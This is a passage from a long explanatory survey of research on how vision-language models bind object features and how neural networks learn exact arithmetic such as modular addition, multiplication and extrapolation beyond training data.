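*Winoground* (2022), by Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, consists of 400 examples, each with two images and two captions that contain the same words in a different order, such as "some plants surrounding a lightbulb" and "a lightbulb surrounding some plants". Under the strictest metric, a model gets an example right only if it scores both correct image-caption pairs above both incorrect ones. Random scores would do this one time in six.

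*Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024) introduced MMVP, a test of models that answer questions about images. The researchers searched for pairs of images whose CLIP vectors had a cosine similarity above 0.95 but whose vectors from DINOv2, a model trained on images alone, had a cosine similarity below 0.6. They wrote simple questions about the differences, such as whether a dog faces left or right. A model gets credit for a pair only if it answers correctly for both images.

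*Vision language models are blind* (Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues, 2024) tests models on simple shapes, so that world knowledge would help little. Its seven tasks include judging whether two circles overlap, counting the points where two lines cross, and naming the circled letter in a word.

| Test | Chance | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winoground, strictest score | 16.7% | CLIP 8%, best model 14.5% | 85.5% |
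| MMVP, pairs | 25% | all below 25% except GPT-4V and Gemini | 95.7% of single questions |
| Simple shapes, average of seven tasks | 24% | average 58%, best model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) 78% | researchers expected 100% |

None of these tests measures binding alone. *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023) cites a finding that 19.5% of Winoground's examples need complex reasoning and 12.5% use unusual wording. A model can also score below chance because it prefers the same image whatever the caption, so it never gets both captions right. Most models scored zero on the examples whose two images came from the same photo series, which suggests that they did this.

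MMVP's images were chosen because CLIP had trouble with them, so the scores don't show how often ordinary pictures cause trouble. The human figure is for single questions. If people's mistakes were independent, they would get both questions in a pair right about 92% of the time.

The test with simple shapes shows that a model can give a familiar answer instead of one based on the picture. When Gemini 1.5 Pro miscounted more than five overlapping circles, it answered "5" 99.74% of the time, probably because of the five-ring Olympic logo. Moving the shapes apart raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy at counting circles from 66% to 100%, so its errors evidently came from the overlap and not from an inability to count that high.

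These scores are out of date, since they all come from models released by early 2025. Newer models are much better on some visual tasks. In three task categories of *Blind-Spots-Bench* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 31%, 64% and 46%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 66%, 82% and 84%.

Models still do poorly on harder images. *An Exam for Active Observers* (2026) tested six leading models on 85 problems, such as counting tangled loops or listing the order in which lines cross. The best, GPT-5.5, solved 10.6% and Claude Fable 5 solved 3.5%, while three people averaged 96.1%. GPT-5.5 solved only two problems without the images, so the text alone was rarely enough to find the answer. The test has only five problems per task, and many tasks also require tracing a line or a boundary, so failures there may have little to do with binding. The results date from July 2026, and later models may do better.

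### Missing, misaligned or unused

A model may mix up two objects' properties for different reasons, which need different fixes. The image vector may not encode which property belongs to which object, it may encode that information in a form that doesn't match the caption's, or the language model that receives the vector may not use the information.

To measure how much of the pairing between colour and shape is missing, Huang and colleagues drew pictures of 18 coloured shapes. Each picture used six colours and six shapes, which makes 36 possible objects. Someone who already knows the colours and shapes needs about 33 more bits to identify the 18 objects present. The researchers gave the pictures to DINOv2, which produces one summary vector for the whole image and one vector for each small patch, and trained probes to list the objects.

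| Vectors | Probe | Bits recovered, of about 33 |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | linear | 0.3 |
| Summary | quadratic (multiplies pairs of coordinates) | 12.5 |
| Summary | four-layer network | 13.9 |
| All patches | attention, then quadratic | 31.0 |

The linear probe identified fairly well which colours and shapes were present, but it recovered almost no information about how they were paired. The quadratic probe recovered nearly as much as the deep network. A restricted version that multiplied a colour readout by a shape readout for each object was only 2.4 bits worse than the full quadratic probe. This suggests that the summary vector contains something like a compressed and incomplete tensor product. The patch vectors contained nearly all the pairing information, and the probe almost always attended to the object's patch. Having a vector for each patch helps with binding for the same reason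 that having a vector for each token helps with search.

These figures are lower bounds, because a better probe might recover more. They also depend on the image. When Huang and colleagues tilted the camera so that objects hid one another, the share of the pairing that probes could recover fell from 59% to 45%.

In *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025) found that CLIP's image and caption vectors for simple scenes each contain information about which colour belongs to which object, even though CLIP often matches images to the wrong captions. They used pictures of two objects and captions such as "red cube and blue sphere". CLIP chose the right caption over one with the colours swapped 50 to 58% of the time. But linear probes could read the colour of a given object with 95 to 99% accuracy from the image vector and at least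 99% from the caption vector, when tested on pairings of colour and object that were not in their training data.

A small example shows how both results can be true. Suppose the image vectors are (1, 1, 0) for the correct scene and (1, −1, 0) for the swapped one, and their caption vectors are (1, 0, 1) and (1, 0, −1), respectively. A probe can read the pairing from the second coordinate of the image and the third coordinate of the caption. But every image has a dot product of 1 with every caption, so the dot product can't identify the matching caption. A linear map that moves the captions' third coordinate into the second gives matching pairs a dot product of 2 and mismatched pairs a dot product of 0.

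Koishigarina and colleagues trained such a map for CLIP's caption vectors without changing either of its two networks. Accuracy rose to 94 to 97% on the artificial scenes. Gains were smaller on ordinary photographs, where accuracy on ARO's attributes rose from 63% to 69%. The map also made CLIP slightly worse at classifying pictures of single objects.

Their probes' high scores should be compared with more than the 12% expected from picking one of eight colours at random, because someone who knows which two colours are in the picture can guess between them and be right about half the time. In a control, the researchers trained a network to recognise properties without linking them to objects, and a probe on its image vectors still reached 66%. The probes on CLIP did much better than that, but their accuracy fell from about 90% to about 60% as the number of objects in the picture grew, so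 the information is weaker in crowded pictures. This partly reconciles the study with Huang and colleagues' result for 18 objects, though the two used different models and probes.

Models that answer questions about images usually receive all the patch vectors, so a weak summary vector shouldn't limit them much, but the patch vectors may still lack details. In *Eyes Wide Shut?*, two models built on CLIP did badly on the same kinds of question as CLIP, with correlations above 0.7, though these cover only nine kinds of question. Larger CLIP models trained on more data improved on just two of the nine. Stronger evidence is that adding DINOv2's vectors to CLIP's made a question-answering model better at visual details, which implies that CLIP's vectors were part of the problem.

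Two small open models failed to use information about simple shapes that their image vectors contained. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues trained linear probes on these vectors, and the probes were at least 99.47% accurate at judging whether circles overlapped and counting line crossings. Switching to a larger language model while keeping the same image network also improved results on related tasks. But the researchers trained each probe on thousands of images for one question, whereas the language model has to answer any question from the same vectors. They suspect the models fail partly because the image network processes the image without any information about the question.

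### What happens when the picture gets crowded

People also make binding errors when they have to answer quickly. They may report a red square after glimpsing a green square and a red circle. Given time, they look at the objects one by one, and the errors mostly disappear. Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024) compared models against this human pattern in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*.

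GPT-4o and three other models had to report whether a picture contained a target object. When the target was a green circle among red circles, they were always right, even with 50 distractors. When it was a green L among red Ls and green Ts, accuracy was about 90% with five objects and fell substantially as more were added. Both tasks had the same number of objects, but in the second, neither "green" nor "L" alone was enough to identify the target.

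Counting accuracy was high up to about five objects and dropped sharply from six. It was highest when every object had its own colour and shape, and lowest when all the objects were identical. Campbell and colleagues interpret this as interference between objects that share features. But identical red squares have no different colours to swap, so the confusion must involve something else, perhaps which locations have already been counted.

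Their third task isolates the effect better. The models had to list every object in scenes that had similar numbers of objects but differed in how many features the objects shared. For instance, a green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle could lead a model to report a yellow X. Errors rose with the number of such groups of three. In an analogy task, showing pairs of objects in separate images instead of one raised the share of problems in which GPT-4V listed all the features correctly from 85% to 100%.

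Campbell and colleagues conclude that binding errors are a sign of useful structure. A model with a separate, unrelated vector for every combination of color and shape would never confuse a red square with a red circle, but nothing it learned about red squares would carry over to red circles. Using the same representation of red for all red things allows that transfer but also causes the errors. Most of the models they tested were closed, so they couldn't check the vectors.

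*Binding Visual Features Point by Point* (Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues, 2026) compared the object vectors of the open model Qwen2.5-VL with two idealised patterns. The vectors correlated more strongly with the pattern in which objects share features (0.93) than with the one that has a separate vector for each combination of features (0.63). In search tasks, the model attended mainly to the distractors that shared a feature with the target.

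They then fine-tuned one version of the model to answer directly and another to first write the position, colour and shape of each object, one at a time. Both learned to count the objects in the training images, which had up to 10. On images with 11 to 15 objects, the first version's accuracy fell to 0% for the larger counts, while the second continued to do well. Both versions struggled with photographs, even at object counts they had trained on.

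Writing the positions appears to change where such a model's attention goes in the picture. In Molmo, an open model trained to point at objects, attention focused on one object at a time as the model wrote each pair of coordinates. When the researchers replaced the attention pattern for one object with the pattern for another, the model tended to write the second object's coordinates. But someone has to supply worked examples for each task, which Haputhanthri and colleagues consider impractical for a wide range of tasks.

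### How language models bind words

A language model keeps a separate vector for each token, so it doesn't have to add the word vectors of a sentence together. But it still has to record which words go together. Given "Ann loves pie, Bob loves jam", it must be able to answer "Who loves pie?"

Feng and Steinhardt proposed in 2023 that models attach matching tags to the hidden states of an entity and its attribute. "Ann" and "pie" would both get tag 1, and "Bob" and "jam" tag 2. To answer the question, the model looks for the name with the same tag as "pie". The tags need not depend on what they are attached to, so the same few can be used for any names and foods. This takes much less space than a tensor product, because the number of tags grows with the number of pairs in the text, not with the number of possible combinations.

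In *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025) found a similar scheme for images in the vision-language models they studied, which use an object's location as the tag. They traced binding errors to failures of this mechanism.

Tags based on order become less reliable as a text mentions more entities. Earlier studies with short lists had found that models retrieve a name by its position, such as "the first person mentioned". In *Mixing Mechanisms*, Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025) tested nine language models on ten binding tasks and found that, in longer lists, retrieval by position became noisy for entities in the middle. One plausible reason is that neighbouring positions in the middle, such as the seventh and eighth of fifteen, are harder to tell apart than the first and last.

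The models made up for this with two other mechanisms. One uses the other half of the pair, so that "pie" leads to "Ann". The other uses a direct pointer to "Ann". A pointer may be necessary because attention can't look ahead from "Ann" to "pie", so the model has to store the link at a later word. A simple model combining the three mechanisms agreed 95% with the language models' next-word probabilities.

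## Numbers and exact calculation

Five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock. This is addition modulo 12, in which a total that reaches 12 starts again from 0. It has only 144 possible sums, each with one right answer, so it is a good place to look for exact calculation in a network. The smaller case of addition modulo 2 is the same problem as detecting that exactly one of two properties holds, which no weighted sum can do.

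A clock face suggests a geometry for these sums. Put the number n at an angle of 30n degrees, so that 9 is at 270 degrees and 5 is at 150. The angles add up to 420 degrees, which is a full turn plus 60, the position of 2. A network stores coordinates instead of angles, and the coordinates of the point at angle x are cos x and sin x. Two identities from school trigonometry give the coordinates of the sum:

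cos(x + y) = cos x cos y − sin x sin y

sin(x + y) = sin x cos y + cos x sin y.

With 9 at (0, −1) and 5 at (−0.87, 0.5), the first line gives 0 + 0.5 = 0.5 and the second gives 0.87 + 0 = 0.87, so the result is (0.5, 0.87), the position of 2. The identities multiply coordinates of one number by those of the other, so no linear map can apply them, but attention and MLP layers can approximate the products.

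To answer, the network takes the dot product of this point with the position of every number on the clock. Each number's score is the cosine of the angle between it and the true sum. When the sum is 2, the scores are 1 for 2, 0.87 for 1 and 3, and −1 for 8. Although wrong answers can have nonzero scores, the network still gives the exact answer because it picks the highest-scoring of twelve tokens, which is correct as long as the angular error is smaller than 15 degrees, half the angle between neighbours.

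### A network that learns the clock

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113. There are 12,769 such sums, and they trained it repeatedly on the same random 30%. After about 1,400 passes the network had memorised these but still did badly on the other 8,939. Little visibly changed until around 10,000 passes, when its accuracy on the unseen sums rose to nearly 100%. Alethea Power and colleagues had reported this kind of late jump in 2022 and named it grokking.

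Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered the trained network and found that it uses the clock method. The embedding table places each number on a circle, the attention and MLP layers compute the cosine and sine of the sum, and the output layer compares the result with all 113 candidates.

One circle would leave very little room for error. With 113 numbers on it, neighbours are 3.2 degrees apart, so the tolerance is about 1.6 degrees, and the right answer scores 1 while the nearest wrong answers score 0.9985. The network used five circles, on which adding 1 to a number moves it 14/113, 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113 of a turn. The table shows the scores of some wrong answers on each circle.

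| Candidate | Circle 14 | Circle 35 | Circle 41 | Circle 42 | Circle 52 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Off by 1 | 0.71 | −0.37 | −0.65 | −0.69 | −0.97 | −1.97 |
| Off by 8 | 1.00 | −0.99 | 0.82 | 0.99 | −0.42 | 1.40 |
| Off by 16 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.34 | 0.94 | −0.65 | 2.59 |

On every circle, some wrong answer scores almost as high as the right one. On circle 14, an answer that is off by 8 has moved 112/113 of a turn, which is almost back to the start, so it scores only 0.0015 points below the right answer. But the closest wrong answers differ from circle to circle. With all five circles combined, the highest-scoring wrong answer is off by 16 and scores 2.4 points below the right one. If the five circles count equally, the right answer still scores highest when all five angles are wrong by up to 35 degrees.

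To test causation, the researchers deleted waves from the network's output scores. Deleting the five frequencies reduced performance to chance. Deleting all the others lowered the average penalty on wrong or uncertain answers by 70%, so the rest had been noise. Four more networks, trained from other random starting points, used the same method with different sets of three or four frequencies. *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* doesn't explain why a network ends up with its particular set.

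Networks don't always learn this trigonometric method. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reviews work in which different training settings produced different mechanisms for the same sums, and a proof that the solution with several frequencies has the largest possible margin. The trigonometry also appears outside transformers trained on symbols. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports it in an image generator that learned to add numbers shown as pictures.

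### Why the jump comes so late

The network was learning gradually before its accuracy jumped. Nanda and colleagues measured how well it would have done at each stage of the saved training run with only its five final frequencies, and found that the circles had been forming since about pass 1,400. By pass 9,400 the network relied heavily on them, but the memorised answers were still there and caused errors on new sums. Over the next few thousand passes the network lost the memorised answers, and its accuracy on new sums rose sharply.

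Weight decay, a training setting that shrinks every weight a little at each step, removed the memorised answers. Memorising takes more weight for each additional sum, whereas the circles need the same amount however many sums they cover, so weight decay eventually favours the circles. With no weight decay or similar restraint, the network memorised the training sums and never generalised. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) tries to avoid the delay before generalisation by building in the circular geometry from the start.

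### A line, a helix and the number 85

The natural geometry for ordinary addition, which doesn't wrap round, is a line on which each number's position is proportional to its size. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found such a line in the vectors that GPT-J holds for the numbers 0 to 99, and it explained 99.7% of the variance in the numbers. Adding positions along the line gave the right answer for fewer than 20% of sums with totals under 100, while GPT-J itself got more than 80% of them right. The numbers from 0 to 99 have a standard deviation of about 29, so the unexplained 0.3% of the variance means typical errors of about 1.6, and an answer has to be within 0.5 to round to the correct total.

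They found a set of circles in addition to the line. They describe the vector for a number a as a linear map applied to nine values: a itself, and the cosine and sine of 2πa/T for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100. A line combined with a circle makes a helix. Positions on the T = 10 circle repeat every ten numbers, so 5, 15 and 85 share the same point.

Each circle encodes part of the number, much as decimal digits do. For example, on the circle with T = 10, 47 is at 252 degrees and 38 is at 288. These add up to 180 degrees after removing a full turn, which corresponds to a final digit of 5. On the circle with T = 100, the angles are 169.2 and 136.8 degrees, which add up to 306, the position of 85. If this second angle came out 10 degrees too large, it would give 88 on its own. But numbers ending in 5 are 36 degrees apart on this circle, so 85 is still the closest one. Since 85 and 185 have the same angles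 on both circles, the straight part of the helix is needed to separate them.

To test whether GPT-J uses this helix, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave it a sum with the wrong first number, then replaced the hidden state at that number with the helix's reconstruction of the hidden state for the right number. This raised the score of the right answer by 7.2, compared with 8.3 for the actual hidden state and 3.1 for a curve built from powers of the number. Deleting the helix's directions did about as much harm as deleting the whole hidden state.

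"Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition" does not isolate how GPT-J's MLP layers multiply the cosines and sines, so the model's use of trigonometric identities remains a hypothesis. The evidence that the model builds a helix for the sum was weaker in Llama 3.1 8B, which got 98% of the sums right, compared with 80.5% for GPT-J. On tasks such as multiplying by 1.5, a generic summary of the hidden state with the same number of dimensions did better than the helix, so number vectors contain information that the helix misses.

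GPT-J's mistakes look like those such a code would produce. Over 70% of its wrong numerical answers were off by exactly 10, so the final digit was right. Kantamneni and Tegmark found no sign that the model was failing to carry. They suspect the errors arise in the last layers, where many neurons raise the scores of all answers that end in the same digit.

### Size and remainder

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, had already tested the same split between approximate size and remainder in GPT-2-XL (1.5 billion parameters), after fine-tuning it on sums of numbers up to 260. They treated the output scores as a mixture of waves running across the possible answers. Slow waves raise the scores of all answers of roughly the right size, while fast waves, with periods of 2, 5 or 10, raise the scores of all answers with the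 right remainder on division by that period. The researchers then filtered out either the slow waves or the fast ones.

| Waves removed | From attention and MLPs | From attention only | From MLPs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.7% correct | | |
| Slow (size) | 5.9% | 99.1% | 35.9% |
| Fast (remainder) | 27.1% | 78.4% | 98.1% |

The MLPs do nearly all the estimation of size, and the attention layers do most of the computation of remainders. The model's errors fit this split. Without slow waves in the MLPs, its answers were off by 10, 50 or 100 but had the right final digit. Without fast waves in attention, they were off by less than 6. Anthropic found a similar split between rough size and exact last digit in one of its Claude models.

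The number vectors already contain these periods before any training on sums, in GPT-2-XL and in other models trained on text. Zhou and colleagues show that this happens, but not why. The explanation may resemble the one for the circle of months, since round numbers often appear near other round numbers in text, but that is a guess.

### Addition by many small rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied single neurons in four models, mainly Llama 3 8B. They found that about 200 neurons in each of that model's middle and late layers were enough for most of its arithmetic. Each neuron responds to a simple pattern. On 226 − 68, for instance, one neuron fires because the result is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range.

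Several rules of this kind can together give the answer, though no single one does. Suppose one neuron promotes the numbers from 150 to 180, another promotes those from 135 to 165, and a third promotes every number that ends in 8. Only 158 is promoted by all three.

Nikankin and colleagues sorted 91% of the important neurons into types of rule and then switched off one type at a time. On problems to which the rule applied, accuracy dropped from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points, and by less on other problems. The remaining accuracy came from other rules that also applied. When they switched off neurons of several relevant types at once, accuracy collapsed, falling far more than when they switched off the same number of neurons with irrelevant rules.

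The researchers expected wrong answers where too few rules applied, but slightly more rules applied to the failed problems than to the solved ones. The two groups differed instead in how strongly the rules pushed the right answer, and only by a small amount, so the account predicts poorly which sums will fail. The researchers also chose the categories of rule by eye, and they acknowledge that people may see patterns in neurons that the model doesn't use as such.

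The helix and the rules are compatible up to a point. A neuron that fires for results ending in 8 responds to the circle with T = 10, and one that fires for a range responds to the line or a circle with a long period. The two descriptions differ on whether the model first computes the sum as a single intermediate result. GPT-J seems to, because nine values describing the helix of a + b can stand in for much of the last token's hidden state. In Llama, that fit is weaker and the neurons are more varied, so the many rules look like the better description.

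### Long sums and near misses

All these sums involve numbers short enough to be one token. In *AI-rithmetic*, Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026) asked models from 2024 and 2025 to add two numbers of equal length, from 1 to 100 digits, and to write only the answer. As the numbers grew, accuracy fell well below 100% for every model except a version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that usually ran a short program. Most had a noticeable error rate by 20 digits. Some of these models can reason in hidden text before they answer, so the test understates the errors models make when they have to answer at once.

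Two kinds of mistake account for 88% of Claude Opus 4.1's addition errors, 63% of GPT-5's and 92% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. In one, the model misaligns the two numbers by a few places before adding them. GPT-5, which mostly made this mistake, was more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, probably because its tokens hold three digits each.

The other mistake is to carry when a column adds up to 9, or to fail to carry when it adds up to 10. These errors seem to occur independently, with the same small probability p in each such column, so a sum with n of these columns is free of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. About 19% of the columns in a random sum add up to 9 or 10. If p were 1%, a sum of two 100-digit numbers would be free of these errors about 83% of the time.

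*Close enough?* (Bolton, Tilaye and Day, 2026) summarises Wen and colleagues' explanation of carrying errors in addition. The carry into a column is the whole-number part of a running total from the columns to its right. For 5,555 + 4,444 that total is 0.9999 at the left end, and for 5,555 + 4,445 it is 1. A model that represents the total with a little noise will sometimes round it the wrong way and get the first digit wrong. The clock is less prone to this error because its possible answers are a fixed distance apart, whereas totals like these can get closer together as the numbers get longer.

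Multiplication errors don't follow this pattern. Bolton and colleagues gave five small open models 16,991 multiplication problems, up to three digits by four, with no written steps or tools. Parity stood out in the errors, which the noise model fitted worse than a constant would.

| Model | Products correct | Wrong tens digits with the right parity |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-2B | 56% | 93% |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 61% | 70% |
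| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 50% | 68% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 29% | 44% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 25% | 45% |

When Qwen3.5-2B got a tens digit wrong, the wrong and correct digits were nearly always both odd or both even, which would happen about 44% of the time by chance. Its wrong answers were also close in size to the correct ones, off by 1.1% on average. Representing digits as positions on circles would explain the odd-even pattern. Odd and even would sit 180 degrees apart on one circle and tolerate 90 degrees of error, while ten digits on one circle would tolerate only 18. But Bolton and colleagues didn't look inside the models, and the two weakest, which may have been guessing, didn't show the pattern.

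### Why multiplication is hard to learn in one step

In the product 23 × 14 = 322, the last digit comes from 3 × 4 = 12, which gives a 2 and carries 1. The middle digit needs 3 × 1 and 2 × 4 plus the carry, which makes 12 again, so another 2 and another 1 to carry. The first digit is 2 × 1 + 1 = 3. In general, if aᵢ and bⱼ are the digits counted from the right, starting at 0, the running value for position k is

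ĉₖ = (sum of aᵢ × bⱼ over all i + j = k) + carry from position k − 1.

Dividing ĉₖ by 10 gives the digit as the remainder and the carry as the whole-number quotient. When multiplying two four-digit numbers, the digit at position 3 depends on 10 digit products, and the digit at position 6 depends on all 16.

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained a two-layer transformer on 80,800 such problems, with digits in reverse order so that it could start from the easy end. It got fewer than 1% of them right, although 81% of its individual digits were correct. It had learned the last three digits and the very first one, and then stopped improving. A transformer with 12 layers got stuck in the same place. (Bai and colleagues cite a pretrained model with 2 billion parameters that reached 95% with fine-tuning, so size together with pretraining does help.)

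The stuck network wasn't using the products it needed. Changing an early digit of the question barely affected its scores for the middle digits of the answer, and a linear probe recovered ĉₖ poorly from its hidden states. It probably got stuck for the same reason that long chains of lookups are hard to learn. With one product missing, the digit is usually still wrong, so learning only some of the products barely reduces the training loss.

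Either of two changes made the same small network succeed. The first was to write out the partial products and running totals in the training examples, then remove eight tokens of this working with every pass through the data until only the question and answer were left. The network then reached 100% accuracy on unseen problems without writing any steps. The second was to keep the examples as they were and add a second training goal, predicting ĉₖ at each answer position from inside the second layer, which gave 99% accuracy.

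Bai and colleagues traced what the first successful network had learned. Its first layer picks out pairs of digits and stores information about their products at earlier positions in the text, and its second layer collects the products needed for each answer digit. Its hidden states place the ten digits at the corners of two parallel pentagons, one for even digits and one for odd, a pattern produced by waves with periods of 2 and 5. The hidden states of the failed network had no visible pattern. Two layers were therefore enough for the calculation, but ordinary training didn't find a way to do it. The remedy relies on someone who already knows the method and can supply the running totals.

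*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) attributes the difficulty of learning multiplication to how the problem is written down. In a line of text, the digits that must be combined are far apart. When the problem is laid out as a grid of products, as in long multiplication, each step needs only neighbouring cells, and a network with 321 parameters can learn the task. Larkin and Simon's point about diagrams therefore applies to networks too.

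### What the exact cases have in common

Addition modulo 113 uses only 113 numbers. With 30% of the possible sums in training, each number appears about 34 times as the first term and about as often as the second, so the test sums only pair familiar numbers in new ways. If a number were missing from every training sum, nothing in training would have moved its embedding to the correct place on the circle.

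Nanda and colleagues varied these conditions. When trained on 10 or 20% of the sums, the network hadn't generalised after 40,000 passes. With 60% or more, it generalised at once, without grokking. For addition modulo 53, which has only 2,809 sums, it never generalised at the original weight decay but did at five times that strength, probably because so small a table is easy to memorise. Exactness here depended on the balance between how much there was to memorise and how strongly weight decay discouraged memorising it.

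There are infinitely many whole numbers, so a model that answers in digits must apply its method to numbers of lengths that were rare in its training data. Sums of numbers below 100 form a finite set, but GPT-J learned them as a by-product of training to predict text, where one wrong total adds very little to the loss.

Training a model on most of a finite set of sums may not be enough for it to learn the rest. Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2 small, a model with 124 million parameters, from random weights on 80% of the sums of numbers up to 260. It got 54% of the test sums right. When they started it with the number vectors that the published GPT-2 had learned from text, and kept those fixed, it reached 100% in all five runs. Those vectors already had components with periods of 2, 5 and 10, so a geometry learned from ordinary writing made the exact answers learnable. The test sums came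 from the same range as the training sums, so the experiment doesn't show whether the model can add larger numbers.

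## Why structure learned from noisy and incomplete data fails outside it

Venkatasubramanian's comparison of GPT models to circles drawn in noisy dots combines three different problems. The dots may be slightly out of place, which is measurement noise. They may leave out part of the circle, which is missing coverage. Or the learner may connect them with a rule other than a circle, which is the wrong form of solution. More dots reduce the effect of measurement noise, but they can't fill a gap if they all come from the part of the circle already covered, and they don't necessarily change the rule.

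### A circle drawn from noisy dots

Suppose the circle has a radius of 1, and 1,000 dots lie around it, each moved inwards or outwards by a random amount, typically 0.05. The task is to estimate the circle's distance from the centre in any direction. Copying the nearest dot's distance gives an error of about 0.05, because it also copies that dot's displacement. A million dots wouldn't help, since the nearest one would be just as displaced. Averaging all 1,000 distances gives the radius to within about 0.0016 (0.05/√1000), and averaging a million would give it to within 0.00005. Averaging is more accurate because it relies on the true distance being the same in every direction.

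Now suppose all 1,000 dots come from one quarter of the circle. The table compares four ways of using them.

| Method | Typical error on the quarter with dots | Typical error on the opposite side |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the nearest dot's distance | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Fit a circle (its centre and radius) | 0.003 | 0.03 |
| Fit a cubic polynomial in the angle | 0.003 | 0.65 |
| Fit a fifth-degree polynomial in the angle | 0.004 | 40 |

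The three fitted curves are about equally good on the quarter with dots. On the opposite side, the fitted circle is off by 3% of the radius and the fifth-degree polynomial by 40 times the radius. The polynomial's error comes from noise, since a polynomial fitted to perfect dots would also give the constant distance. Extending the curve across the gap then multiplies a tiny error by about 10,000. A hundred times as many dots from the same quarter would cut the errors by a factor of ten, but the fifth-degree polynomial would still be off by 4 times the radius.

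Noise alone therefore doesn't prevent generalisation. All four methods had the same noisy dots, so their results in the gap differed because of their inductive bias, each method's preference for some solutions over others. Even the lookup did tolerably there, because copying the nearest dot's distance from the centre suits a circle, where that distance never changes. A bias also has to match the true shape. If the dots had come from an ellipse, the fitted circle would have been wrong in the gap too.

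### Networks that continue in a straight line

Even with perfect training data, a model with the wrong functional form can fail outside that data. The input to a ReLU unit, w · x + b, rises steadily, falls steadily or stays constant along any straight line out from the origin, so the unit switches on or off at most once. Beyond the last switch, each unit's output is either zero or a straight line, so a two-layer network's prediction, a weighted sum of these outputs, is also a straight line.

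Along any straight line of inputs, a ReLU network's output must eventually become linear, because the network has finitely many linear pieces. *How Neural Networks Extrapolate* (2020) proves that in two-layer networks this happens soon after the line leaves the training range. The proof assumes the NTK regime, in which a very wide network's weights barely move during training. In experiments, networks of other depths and widths behaved the same way.

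For example, suppose a network perfectly learns x² + y², the quantity that separated the disc from the ring, from points within 3 of the centre. If it continues beyond them at the slope it had at the edge, which is 6, it would predict 9 + 6 × 7 = 51 at a distance of 10, but the correct value is 100. If the network received x² and y² as inputs instead, the rule would be a weighted sum, and a straight-line continuation would be correct. The choice of input is an inductive bias, and it can matter more than the amount of data.

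Language models mostly use smoother activation functions than ReLU and rescale their vectors between layers, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. Some failures also occur within the training range. The single-vector search model that failed on new questions had been trained on every document it needed to retrieve.

### Going by texture instead of shape

Data can also be incomplete because it lacks examples where two rules would give different answers. In ordinary photographs, a cat's outline nearly always appears with a cat's fur, so a network can label the picture correctly from either. Researchers call it shortcut learning when a network learns a rule that works on its training data but isn't the one its makers intended.

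In 2019, Robert Geirhos and colleagues published a well-known case in image recognition. They made pictures that combined the outline of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. Of the answers that matched either the outline or the texture, 96% of people's matched the outline, compared with 22% of those from ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. The researchers then retrained ResNet-50 on photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the object. Its share of outline answers rose to 81%.

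Larger models have since closed most of the gap, and a Google vision model with 22 billion parameters reached 87% in 2023. The original diagnosis is also disputed. In 2025, Burgert and colleagues suppressed shape, texture and colour one at a time instead of setting them against each other, and concluded that the older networks relied mainly on small local shapes. If so, those networks were still using a shortcut, but they weren't ignoring shape.

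Although the repainted photographs were less realistic than the originals, they gave a better result because they removed a coincidence the network had relied on.

### Predicting planets without gravity

Kepler found in the early seventeenth century that planets move in ellipses, and his rules predicted their positions well. Newton later derived those ellipses from a law of gravity,

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

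in which m₁ and m₂ are the masses of two bodies, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The law also answers questions that Kepler's ellipses don't address. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, asked whether a transformer that predicts orbits makes the same step.

Researchers simulated 10 million solar systems with up to ten planets each and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the planets' next positions. On new systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation. Its average squared error 100 steps ahead was about a thousandth that of a baseline that predicts the planet hasn't moved.

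One test of a model's understanding starts from the no-free-lunch theorem, which states roughly that no learning method beats another on average if any rule could have produced the data. Every method must therefore favour some rules, and researchers can find out which by giving it a few examples of a new task and checking its predictions for the remaining cases. A network that had learned Newtonian mechanics should learn to predict forces from a few examples, since a force follows directly from the masses and positions.

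The researchers fine-tuned the transformer on our own solar system, giving it the true force at 1% of the points, and it predicted the force poorly at the rest. They then fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in 9,000 simulated systems and used a search program to find the formula that best fitted its predictions. Five samples of predictions gave five different formulas, one of which, cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), leaves out the distance.

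For comparison, a simple lookup received the true state of each system (masses, relative positions and velocities) and predicted from the two most similar training cases. The search program recovered Newton's law from the lookup's predictions in all five samples. The training examples were therefore sufficient even for a lookup, once it had a good measure of which situations were alike.

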